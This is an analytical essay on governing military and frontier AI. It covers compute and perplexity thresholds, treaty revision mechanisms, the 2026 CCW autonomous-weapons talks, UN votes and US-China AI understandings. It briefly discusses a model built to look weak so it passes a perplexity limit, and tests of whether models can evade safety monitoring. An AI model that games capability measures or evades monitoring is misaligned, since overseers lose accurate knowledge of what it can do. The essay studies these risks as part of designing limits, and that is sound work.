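Developers usually keep their training figures secret, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These included some that advanced the state of the art, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. When Anthropic supported SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, it called the threshold of 10²⁶ a starting point. Since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, although McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its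 competitors.

The disclosure matters for any treaty that relies on finding data centres. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. Ten thousand of them, about as many as a state might hide from satellites, would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations but only 29 days for 10²⁵. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum contributor called the news really bad for agreements that depend on checking computing power. Another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models may not include the strongest ones. Even so, each improvement in training methods forces a treaty to lower its threshold and so to cover data centres that are harder to find.

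Using a count of operations also means assuming that each operation adds about as much capability as any other. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on advanced AI were largely based on the assumption that progress came from larger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to methods that let a finished model reason for longer. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that different kinds of training yield different amounts of capability from the same amount of computing.

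Regulators could use test scores instead, but tests also become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The best model scored 43.9 percent when researchers published the test in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. Because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, a model can hardly score above 93 percent unless it was trained on the test's answers. A rule that applied to models scoring above 90 percent would have covered none in 2020, and it could not distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one today.

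Somebody has to be able to revise a rule on AI, because the pace of progress changes. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Negotiators might try to make a rule adjust automatically, for example by halving a threshold every eight months, but a schedule based on the earlier trend would soon have fallen behind.

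### Who can revise a treaty, and who can stop them

Treaties have at least five ways to handle change, and they differ mainly in who holds a veto.

| Tool | Example | Who can start a change | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework with later protocols | CCW (1980) | Any member can propose a protocol | Any member, since members decide by consensus |
| Technical schedules | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Any member | A single objection sends the change to a conference of all members, where just over a third of those voting can defeat it |
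| Review conference | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Members meet every five years | Any member can block a joint conclusion, and each recognised nuclear power can veto an amendment |
| Expiry date | Hague declaration on balloons (1899) | Nobody needs to, because the rule lapses on a set date | A renewal does not bind states that refuse it |
| Delegation to a technical body | International Civil Aviation Organization (1944) | Its council, by a two-thirds vote | A majority of member states |

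A framework lets states begin with whatever they already agree on. The CCW started with three protocols in 1980, and its members added the ban on blinding lasers as a fourth in 1995. No member has to join every protocol, which makes the framework easier to accept but also lets the states whose conduct matters most stay out of the most important protocol.

A member that wants to change the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of chemicals sends a proposal to the organisation that runs the convention, whose executive council makes a recommendation. If the council favours the change and no member objects within 90 days, the change passes without a vote or ratification by parliaments. A government that wants to stop a change therefore has to object openly.

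Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its schedules of listed chemicals after a former Russian spy and his daughter were poisoned with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. They agreed to list such agents in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The delay was tolerable because the general purpose criterion already banned any poison intended as a weapon, listed or not. An AI treaty that relied only on a computing threshold would have no such protection. If the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, it falls about tenfold in 27 months.

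Review conferences guarantee discussion but not agreement, and they give states a regular opportunity to link the treaty to other disputes. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document in 2015 and again in 2022, when Russia alone blocked the text over passages about the Ukrainian nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia, which its troops had occupied.

Delegation is the quickest of the five. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization can adopt a new safety standard, which takes effect after a few months unless most member states object. A country that can't comply may declare that its practice differs. But the treaty excludes military aircraft, which states still regulate themselves.

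The EU's threshold is similarly flexible. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure unless the European Parliament or a sufficient majority of governments objects within three months, and it can also designate a model below that figure. Bremmer and Suleyman want something comparable for the world, a "Geotechnology Stability Board" modelled on the body that monitors global finance. But the EU's members share courts and a parliament, and it is hard to imagine the United States and China letting a board they cannot veto set limits for their armed forces.

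### What flexibility buys, and for whom

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) that flexibility can make agreement possible. States often don't know who will gain from a treaty. If they can learn from experience and renegotiate, a bad result binds them for a few years instead of indefinitely. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she examined a random sample of agreements and found that states facing more uncertainty were more likely to limit how long an agreement lasts. In one of her main cases, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, West Germany and Italy did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever under an untested arrangement, so the treaty initially ran for 25 years.

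The same arithmetic works for AI weapons. In an earlier example, a state valued a treaty against self-targeting drones at 2, while the drones might turn out to be worth either 0 or 6. Suppose these values cover a five-year period, and that the drones are immature and worth only 1.5 for the first five years. Over ten years, a permanent treaty is worth 2 + 2 = 4 to the state. Staying out is worth 1.5 + 3 = 4.5, where 3 is the average of 0 and 6, so the state refuses to sign. If the treaty instead expires after five years, the state gets 2 in the first period. It then renews for another 2 if the drones have proved useless, or leaves if they are worth 6. Those two outcomes average 4, so the expiring treaty is worth 6 in total and the state signs.

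The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the treaty, which ends exactly when the drones turn out to work. Something like this happened to the first ban on air attack. At The Hague in 1899 an American officer, William Crozier, persuaded delegates to ban dropping explosives from balloons for only five years. He argued that balloons were too inaccurate to be useful, but that a better aircraft might one day strike precisely and shorten wars. During those five years hardly anyone could use the weapon, but by the time states met to renew the ban in 1907, airships and aeroplanes were flying, and France, Germany and Russia stayed out.

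Flexibility may also favour powerful states, which can threaten to leave unless others improve the terms. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set up an international system for mining the deep seabed. The United States and other industrial countries rejected it. In 1994 governments rewrote the mining rules, largely to meet American objections, but the United States still has not joined the convention.

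An expiry date can also give weaker states leverage. In 1995 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide whether to extend it, and those without nuclear weapons obtained several commitments, including a promise to finish negotiating a nuclear test ban by 1996. They also agreed to make the treaty permanent, which left them no future renewal to bargain with. For AI, much would depend on who was ahead on the renewal date. A country that expected to be behind in three years would want a long agreement now, while one that expected to take the lead would want a short one.

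### Lasting principles and precise rules

Governments can also try to avoid revising rules by writing them so generally that no invention makes them obsolete. Since 1899, treaties on war have appealed to "the laws of humanity" for cases they do not cover, and diplomats still cite the phrase in debates on autonomous weapons. The phrase has lasted because it doesn't specify anything that could change, but this also lets governments disagree completely about what it requires.

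Recent texts on military AI are also vague. Sweijs and Romansky report that critics of the first REAIM summit's call to action and of an American political declaration mainly objected that neither defined "responsible AI". Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that most frameworks endorse broad principles such as human oversight but lack metrics suited to how the systems work. An officer with 20 seconds to check a target cannot tell from the phrase "appropriate human judgment" whether that is enough time.

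A rule requiring two minutes would settle that question, but it would become outdated. Better software might present the evidence so clearly that two minutes was longer than necessary, or make recommendations so complicated that two minutes was far too short. Precision also helps people evade a rule, as when Nvidia designed chips to fall just under American export limits. A precise rule can also be useless from the start if negotiators set it at an extreme, as with China's five-part definition of autonomous weapons.

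The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a broad ban with detailed lists, and a norm on targeting could do the same. The treaty might require that an officer have enough time and information to reject a recommendation. An annex could set minimum times and tests for particular kinds of system, and states that did not object to an update would be counted as consenting. If the annex became outdated, the general duty would still apply. This arrangement would be easier to update than a treaty full of numbers. It would be no easier to adopt, since the United States and Russia have already rejected a general requirement for people to review targets.

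### Choosing what to measure

In November 2026 two leading AI companies began arguing in public about what a revisable limit should measure. Their proposals concern agreements between developers, but states would face the same choice.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before exceeding each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also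 titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a limit that moves only after a safety test could still stop a developer that failed. But he may turn out to be right if the developers set the tests themselves.

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which its chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 at one point in a sentence and 1/8 at another. The geometric mean of the two is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, instead.

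In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's abilities come from its skill at prediction, so one number can track progress across the field. He published OpenAI's figures even though they help its competitors. He also lists problems with the measure, including that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture anything a model learns after pretraining.

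Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to do things like solve scientific problems and write code. The table uses Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the limit of 0.89 is hypothetical.

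| Model | Loss | Capability score | If loss could not go below 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Banned |

The limit would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. A low loss shows that a model is at least fairly strong, but a model with a higher loss may be strong too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws a similar lesson from OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little despite being released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have affected few of OpenAI's models before 2026.

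A perplexity limit might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models with the same underlying perplexity and found that their capabilities still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, two years under a fixed limit would produce roughly as much progress as one year without it. Companies would probably put more effort into the kinds of training that the limit didn't cover, so the slowdown could be smaller.

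Developers could also game the perplexity measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every word containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite and it looks weak. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about what happens when a limit is relaxed or broken. Researchers would have kept finding better training methods in the meantime, and a company that had saved them up could advance very quickly. Among rival states, the reward for leaving an agreement would therefore grow each year it lasted. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because even a temporary delay gains time, and participants could amend a crude standard once it existed.

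Kaplan would replace the single limit with a capability score taken after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are more direct measures of what people fear, but a capability score depends on which tests it includes, and companies would have an incentive to hide how much their own research had sped up.

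Both approaches need outsiders with deep access. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to read a developer's training methods and data, and Kaplan suggests placing independent auditors inside the companies. American companies might be able to agree on auditors they all trust. A treaty with China would need auditors inside Anthropic and OpenAI whom Beijing trusted, and auditors inside Moonshot and Alibaba whom Washington trusted.

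## What multilateral talks have produced

Few governments have a leading AI company to inspect, and even fewer could get auditors into one abroad, but all of them can take part in multilateral talks. Since 2013, those talks have produced a long series of declarations, principles and reports, none of which is a binding agreement on military AI.

### Thirteen texts compared

Sweijs and Romansky compared 13 texts dated from 2019 to 2024. Seven concern military AI. These include the first REAIM summit's call to action, an American political declaration, NATO's AI strategy and the principles of the CCW experts. The other six concern AI in general. Only one of the 13, the EU AI Act, is law, and it exempts armed forces.

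Sweijs and Romansky sorted the principles in these texts into seven areas and rated each area for adoptability, verifiability and enforceability.

| Area | What it asks of states | Adoptability | Verifiability | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accordance with international law | Follow existing humanitarian and human rights law | High | Low to medium | Low |
| Responsibility and accountability | Keep people answerable for a system throughout its life | High | Medium | Medium |
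| Explainability and traceability | Understand how a system turns inputs into outputs | Medium | Low, potentially high | Low, potentially high |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Anticipate harm, including harm from biased data | High | High, if prevention has failed | High, under international law |
| Reliability | Field systems that work consistently and predictably | High | Medium | Medium |
| Governability | Be able to notice unintended behaviour and switch a system off | Low | Medium | Low |
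| Exchange of practices | Share what works with other states and with companies | Low | Medium | Low |

The first row suggests that states accept a principle most readily when nobody can check whether they follow it. Six of the seven military texts list international law as their first or second principle, but they seldom name specific treaties or articles. A government can endorse such a principle without changing how it interprets the law.

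The other rows fit this pattern less well. Responsibility and reliability are also highly adoptable, but both score medium on verifiability, the same as the two least adoptable areas. Bias and harm mitigation scores high on everything, but its verifiability rating comes with a condition. Outsiders can see a breach only after prevention has failed, and even then they may be unable to establish that AI was involved. The ratings therefore support the narrower conclusion that states have not widely accepted any principle that outsiders could easily check before someone gets hurt.

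The ratings are also just two researchers' judgments about very broad categories. Responsibility gets a medium score for verifiability, for example, although Sweijs and Romansky write that checking it will remain difficult until states set stricter criteria for each actor. Eleven of the 13 texts mention responsibility, but the military ones don't say where one party's responsibility ends and another's begins. They are similarly vague about explainability. Opaque models sometimes perform better than interpretable ones, and an army needs to know how much performance to give up for a model it can explain.

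Sweijs and Romansky also scored each text's attention to each area as low, medium or high, based on the share of words devoted to it and the amount of detail. The American declaration scores low on international law, which appears in one of its ten points. The CCW experts' principles score high, because four of the 11 deal with it.

They call this method "admittedly rough", and its main weakness is that the length of a passage is a poor measure of how much it requires. Suppose one 1,000-word declaration uses 400 words to encourage "appropriate" testing. Another of the same length has one 20-word sentence that forbids armies to field any system that has failed an independent test. Testing takes up 40 percent of the first text and 2 percent of the second, yet the second would restrict armies far more. Sweijs and Romansky also infer that when many texts mention an area only briefly, states have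 not worked out what it requires. Sometimes that will be right, but a passage can also be short because nobody disagrees.

### Thirteen years in the CCW

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, urged governments to suspend work on weapons that could kill without human involvement. That November the members of the CCW agreed to discuss the subject. They held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up the group of governmental experts.

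In 2019 the members adopted the group's 11 guiding principles. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should review the legality of new weapons, consider the risk that terrorists will acquire them, and avoid hampering peaceful technology. None of the principles forbids a weapon, and governments can support all 11 whether they want a ban or no new rules.

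A review conference in 2021 failed to agree on treaty negotiations. Two years later the members told the experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. This led to the report of September 2026, which includes a working characterisation of autonomous weapons. The report was weaker than earlier drafts and dropped, among other things, the requirement that people review targets selected by AI.

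The next review conference, in November 2026, had to decide what to do with the report. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of its main committees, had proposed negotiating a protocol, a binding treaty under the CCW. His plan allowed 15 days of negotiation in 2027 and 15 more in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish sooner, with 25 days in 2027 alone.

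Most European governments wanted negotiations. On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). Britain did not join them, although 94 percent of British respondents had supported a treaty in a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one.

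On the opening day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that both countries looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules. Israel also opposed them. The United States favoured voluntary norms over a treaty and preferred to let each state set its own controls in line with humanitarian law. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons.

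China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it said it wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but under its narrow five-part definition, such a ban would require it to give up almost nothing. If members instead based a protocol on the 2026 characterisation, China would have to decide whether it wanted limits on weapons it might use.

### How the mandate shrank

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its objections to the rules of procedure later forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Negotiators spent the last two days arguing over a few words behind closed doors. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the successive versions of the wording. Løvold supports a treaty and is critical of both countries, but Reuters also reported the main point, that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome.

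| When | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Evening of 19 November | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Afternoon of 20 November | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law and add rules "where appropriate" |
| Night of 20 November | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
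| About 2 a.m. on 21 November | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions are gone |

The final mandate gives the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts are to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and members will decide only after the drafting is over, according to the legal news service Jurist.

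The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may be the least important of the losses, though it attracted the most attention. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a UN resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the General Assembly adopted the resulting treaty in 2024. That committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, whereas the CCW experts don't know whether they are writing a treaty or guidelines. The dropped reference to prohibitions and restrictions would at least have required them to discuss what armies must not do.

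Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. It goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, because the experts must now draft an instrument and not just elements of one. The Red Cross, which wanted a clear mandate for binding rules, saw it as a failure. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws gave perhaps the fairest verdict, "disappointing but could have been much worse", in a Reuters story that The News International carried as *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

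CCW members can decline to join a protocol, so Russia was blocking rules that it could have opted out of. It may have done so because it expects a protocol to affect it anyway. Other states could cite the text when criticising Russian drones, and Russia's customers might become reluctant to buy them. If so, Russia thinks norms are more powerful than its statements suggest.

### Votes in the General Assembly

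Resolutions on autonomous weapons have passed easily every year since 2023 in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The table shows the votes in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member. The full Assembly votes afterwards.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Against |
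| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Against |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against |

States passed modest resolutions at first, asking the Secretary-General in 2023 to collect their views and in 2024 arranging two days of consultations in New York. On 29 October 2026 they went further and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, as Løvold reports. China did not vote against. Three weeks later, Russia blocked the CCW from using the word "negotiate".

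The majority for a treaty is smaller than the 163 votes suggest, because the resolution did not specify that the instrument should be binding. In November Reuters counted around 100 countries in favour of binding rules within a short time. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign Stop Killer Robots, gives a similar count, though Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to one. The Red Cross reported more than 70 in favour of starting negotiations on a legal instrument, 50 had signed the October statement, and about a dozen supported a one-year deadline. These counts come from different occasions and can't be compared precisely, but support falls as the commitment gets firmer.

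In 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea introduced a separate resolution on military AI. The First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and 6 abstentions. It asked the Secretary-General to gather views, focusing on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, which makes this one of the few UN processes that can take up decision-support systems. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution and against its 2025 successor.

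The American votes changed after the Trump administration took office in January 2025, although neither the weapons nor the resolutions had changed much in a year. A state's support for a non-binding text can evidently depend on which government is in power.

### What a majority can do by itself

A General Assembly resolution on weapons does not bind any state, even those that vote for it. But a majority of states can write a treaty without those that object, and majorities have done so several times.

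The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, is the closest precedent for a text stuck in a forum that decides by consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a UN conference. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. Russia has never joined, and the United States signed but did not ratify. China joined in 2020, seven years after abstaining in that vote.

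States have taken a subject out of the CCW before. When its members could not agree to negotiate on cluster munitions in 2006, Norway started talks elsewhere, and 107 states adopted a ban in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the ban still had some effect on American industry. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced that it would stop making cluster munitions, partly because the political climate had made it hard to get foreign sales approved. However, both sides have used cluster munitions in the war in Ukraine, and in 2023 the United States began supplying them to Ukraine from its stocks.

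A treaty on autonomous weapons that only willing countries joined would probably have similarly mixed results. It would bind drone makers in those countries, which would matter if France, Germany and Italy were among them. American forces would find it awkward to use autonomous weapons in joint operations with allies who had renounced them. But violations would be harder to prove than under the cluster munitions ban. Unexploded bomblets are evidence that someone has used the weapon, while the remains of a drone seldom show whether a pilot or a program chose its target.

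Such a treaty would have little direct effect on Russia or the United States, and members that border Russia might come to regret joining, as some did with the land mine treaty. Its supporters therefore have to choose between a strong text without the main military powers and a weak one with them. Campaigners have chosen the strong text, and the full title of the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) ends with a call to take the issue elsewhere. Governments may wait until 2028, because leaving now would give up the only forum on autonomous weapons in which Russia, China and the United States all have to respond to drafts.

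### The REAIM summits and the Political Declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits partly to discuss the military uses of AI that the CCW leaves out. Each government decides for itself whether to endorse a summit text, so no government can block one. At the first summit, in February 2023, the United States presented a text of its own, the Political Declaration, on using military AI and autonomy responsibly. It published a final version that November.

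| Text | States endorsing | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM blueprint for action, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 | No | No | No |

The call to action of 2023 mostly invited governments to write national strategies, share what they learned and keep people responsible for military AI. The organisers did not invite Russia. Israel attended but did not endorse the text. The Seoul blueprint was more detailed and included the line on human control of nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse the blueprint.

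The Political Declaration has ten measures. States should, for example, review the legality of new systems, have senior officials oversee high-risk uses, train operators to understand a system's limits, test systems throughout their life cycles, and be able to switch them off. The final version omits a pledge on nuclear weapons that appeared in an early one. The measures closely resemble policies the Pentagon already had, which made the declaration easy for Washington to sponsor and gave China and Russia a reason to see it as an American product.

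In February 2026, 85 countries attended the third summit in A Coruña, Spain, and 35 endorsed its declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. It covered chains of command, risk assessment, testing and the sharing of information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even though the text was not binding. Delegates also blamed the reluctance on tension between the United States and its European allies.

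These texts have clearly affected diplomacy. The Dutch government set up an international commission on military AI after the first summit, and the two countries that began the summits later introduced the General Assembly resolution. There is much less evidence that the texts have changed what armies do. The Pentagon requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, which is consistent with the Political Declaration, but that rule dates from 2012, before the Declaration existed. No government has publicised a case in which an army delayed or altered a system because of one of these texts, which would be better evidence.

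The American record since then is not encouraging. In January 2026 the Pentagon told its AI suppliers to accept all lawful uses. That does not contradict the Political Declaration, which also relies on existing law. This is part of the problem, because a state can endorse principles on responsible AI, remove a supplier's limits on autonomous weapons, and still plausibly claim to be consistent.

### Do non-binding texts lead to law?

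Some people see texts like these as preparation for a treaty. Sweijs and Romansky lean towards this view, arguing that states have often reached agreement more easily after someone had done the groundwork. In 1963, for example, the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of principles on the use of outer space, and four years later most of them became binding in the Outer Space Treaty. But both superpowers supported that declaration, while the Assembly's large majorities on military AI no longer include either the United States or Russia.

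Others suspect that governments use non-binding texts to avoid a treaty. In December 2021 the United States opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons and proposed a code of conduct instead, and in 2026 it was still arguing for voluntary norms. Governments can also improve their reputation by endorsing a norm without changing their behaviour, which political scientists call norm signalling. An army that has endorsed several sets of principles on responsible AI can tell its critics that it is already dealing with the problem.

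Neither account explains American policy very well. The United States had endorsed voluntary texts before, but it rejected the A Coruña declaration and voted against three General Assembly resolutions, none of which imposed legal duties. A simple preference for voluntary texts over treaties does not explain those decisions. It seems to have argued for voluntary norms in the CCW mainly because the alternative was a treaty. Russia has been more consistent. It has a veto in the CCW and has endorsed almost nothing outside it.

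The case that these talks prepare the way for a treaty is stronger for governments that already want rules. France, Germany and South Korea endorsed the increasingly detailed texts of 2023, 2024 and 2026, and France and Germany later asked for treaty negotiations. This doesn't prove that endorsing the texts led them to ask for a treaty, since they may have wanted both all along. But officials who have spent three years agreeing on what testing or human responsibility involves will have less to argue about when they draft a treaty.

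The argument about legal form can also distract from what a text requires. A binding protocol that only codified existing law, as some of the November drafts proposed, would constrain an army less than a voluntary promise to give officers a set minimum time to check each target. Still, a binding agreement is harder to abandon, an advantage the American reversal makes plain. A new president can drop a predecessor's political declaration without telling anyone, while leaving a treaty usually requires formal notice and a waiting period, which give other states time to object.

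The experts' draft may be useful whatever the CCW decides in 2028. If Russia or the United States refuses to make it binding, the other members can take the text to the General Assembly or to a conference of their own, as the supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did. They therefore have a reason to spend the next two years drafting prohibitions they would accept themselves, even if the mandate no longer uses the word "prohibitions".

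## What the United States and China have agreed

A treaty that other governments wrote after 2028 would not bind the United States or China unless they joined it. The two governments have been dealing with each other directly. In 2026, their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They have agreed in writing to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. An American official has also described a broader understanding about military decisions, but its content is much less clear.

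### The September summit

China had raised AI as a possible area of cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the two sides did not discuss it in depth, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Before the Beijing summit in May, Chinese analysts told the South China Morning Post that they expected the leaders to focus on matters such as channels for handling military AI risks. Washington proposed something similar four months later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and American officials suggested a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents, as Lonergan (2026) recounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

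Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh of eight. The countries would set up an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange of views would be in November. Separately, their armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

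The White House listed the same dialogue and channel but called their subject "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term.

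The difference could matter because the Trump administration uses "SI" to mean AI in general, while researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. Suppose a small targeting program causes an American drone to sink a Chinese fishing boat. China would call that an AI incident, but an American official who didn't want to report it could argue that the program isn't superintelligent.

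Neither government promised to limit any system. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthroughs and described the Chinese statement as "light on details". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more positive. He thought regular contacts between officials and between the armed forces could make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship.

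### What the leaders said in Shenzhen, and what Bessent said afterwards

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua does not mention weapons, and it presents this as Xi's view, whereas it reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that he also said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

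The next day Bessent went much further. He told CNBC that an agreement on human involvement in military decisions was among the trip's main achievements, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

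Bessent may still be right, since Xinhua's short summary omitted the promise he reported but did not deny it. Governments can also bind themselves orally. In 1933 an international court held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation. But the minister had written down his own words, so nobody doubted what he had promised. Only the American side has reported a promise on military AI, and Bessent worded it in three different ways.

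### Testing the reported understanding

In the first version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". In the third, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The table applies each version to four hypothetical cases.

| Case | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" | "Major military operation" |
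|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves targets from a machine-ranked list, 20 seconds each | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A president orders an air campaign, and software then picks and strikes targets for a week | Breach, unless ordering the campaign counts as involvement | Probably a breach | Allowed, because a person launched it |
| A self-targeting drone kills two soldiers at a border | Breach, unless launching the drone counts as involvement | Allowed, unless two deaths are "major" | Allowed |
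| An air defence system on automatic shoots down a crewed aircraft in peacetime | Breach, unless switching it to automatic counts as involvement | Unclear | Probably allowed, because one shot is hardly an operation |

"Major" could refer to the number of deaths, the kind of weapon or the political consequences. In the fourth case, shooting down one aircraft would kill few people but could start a war. If "major" means large, the understanding leaves out many of the incidents most likely to surprise both governments.

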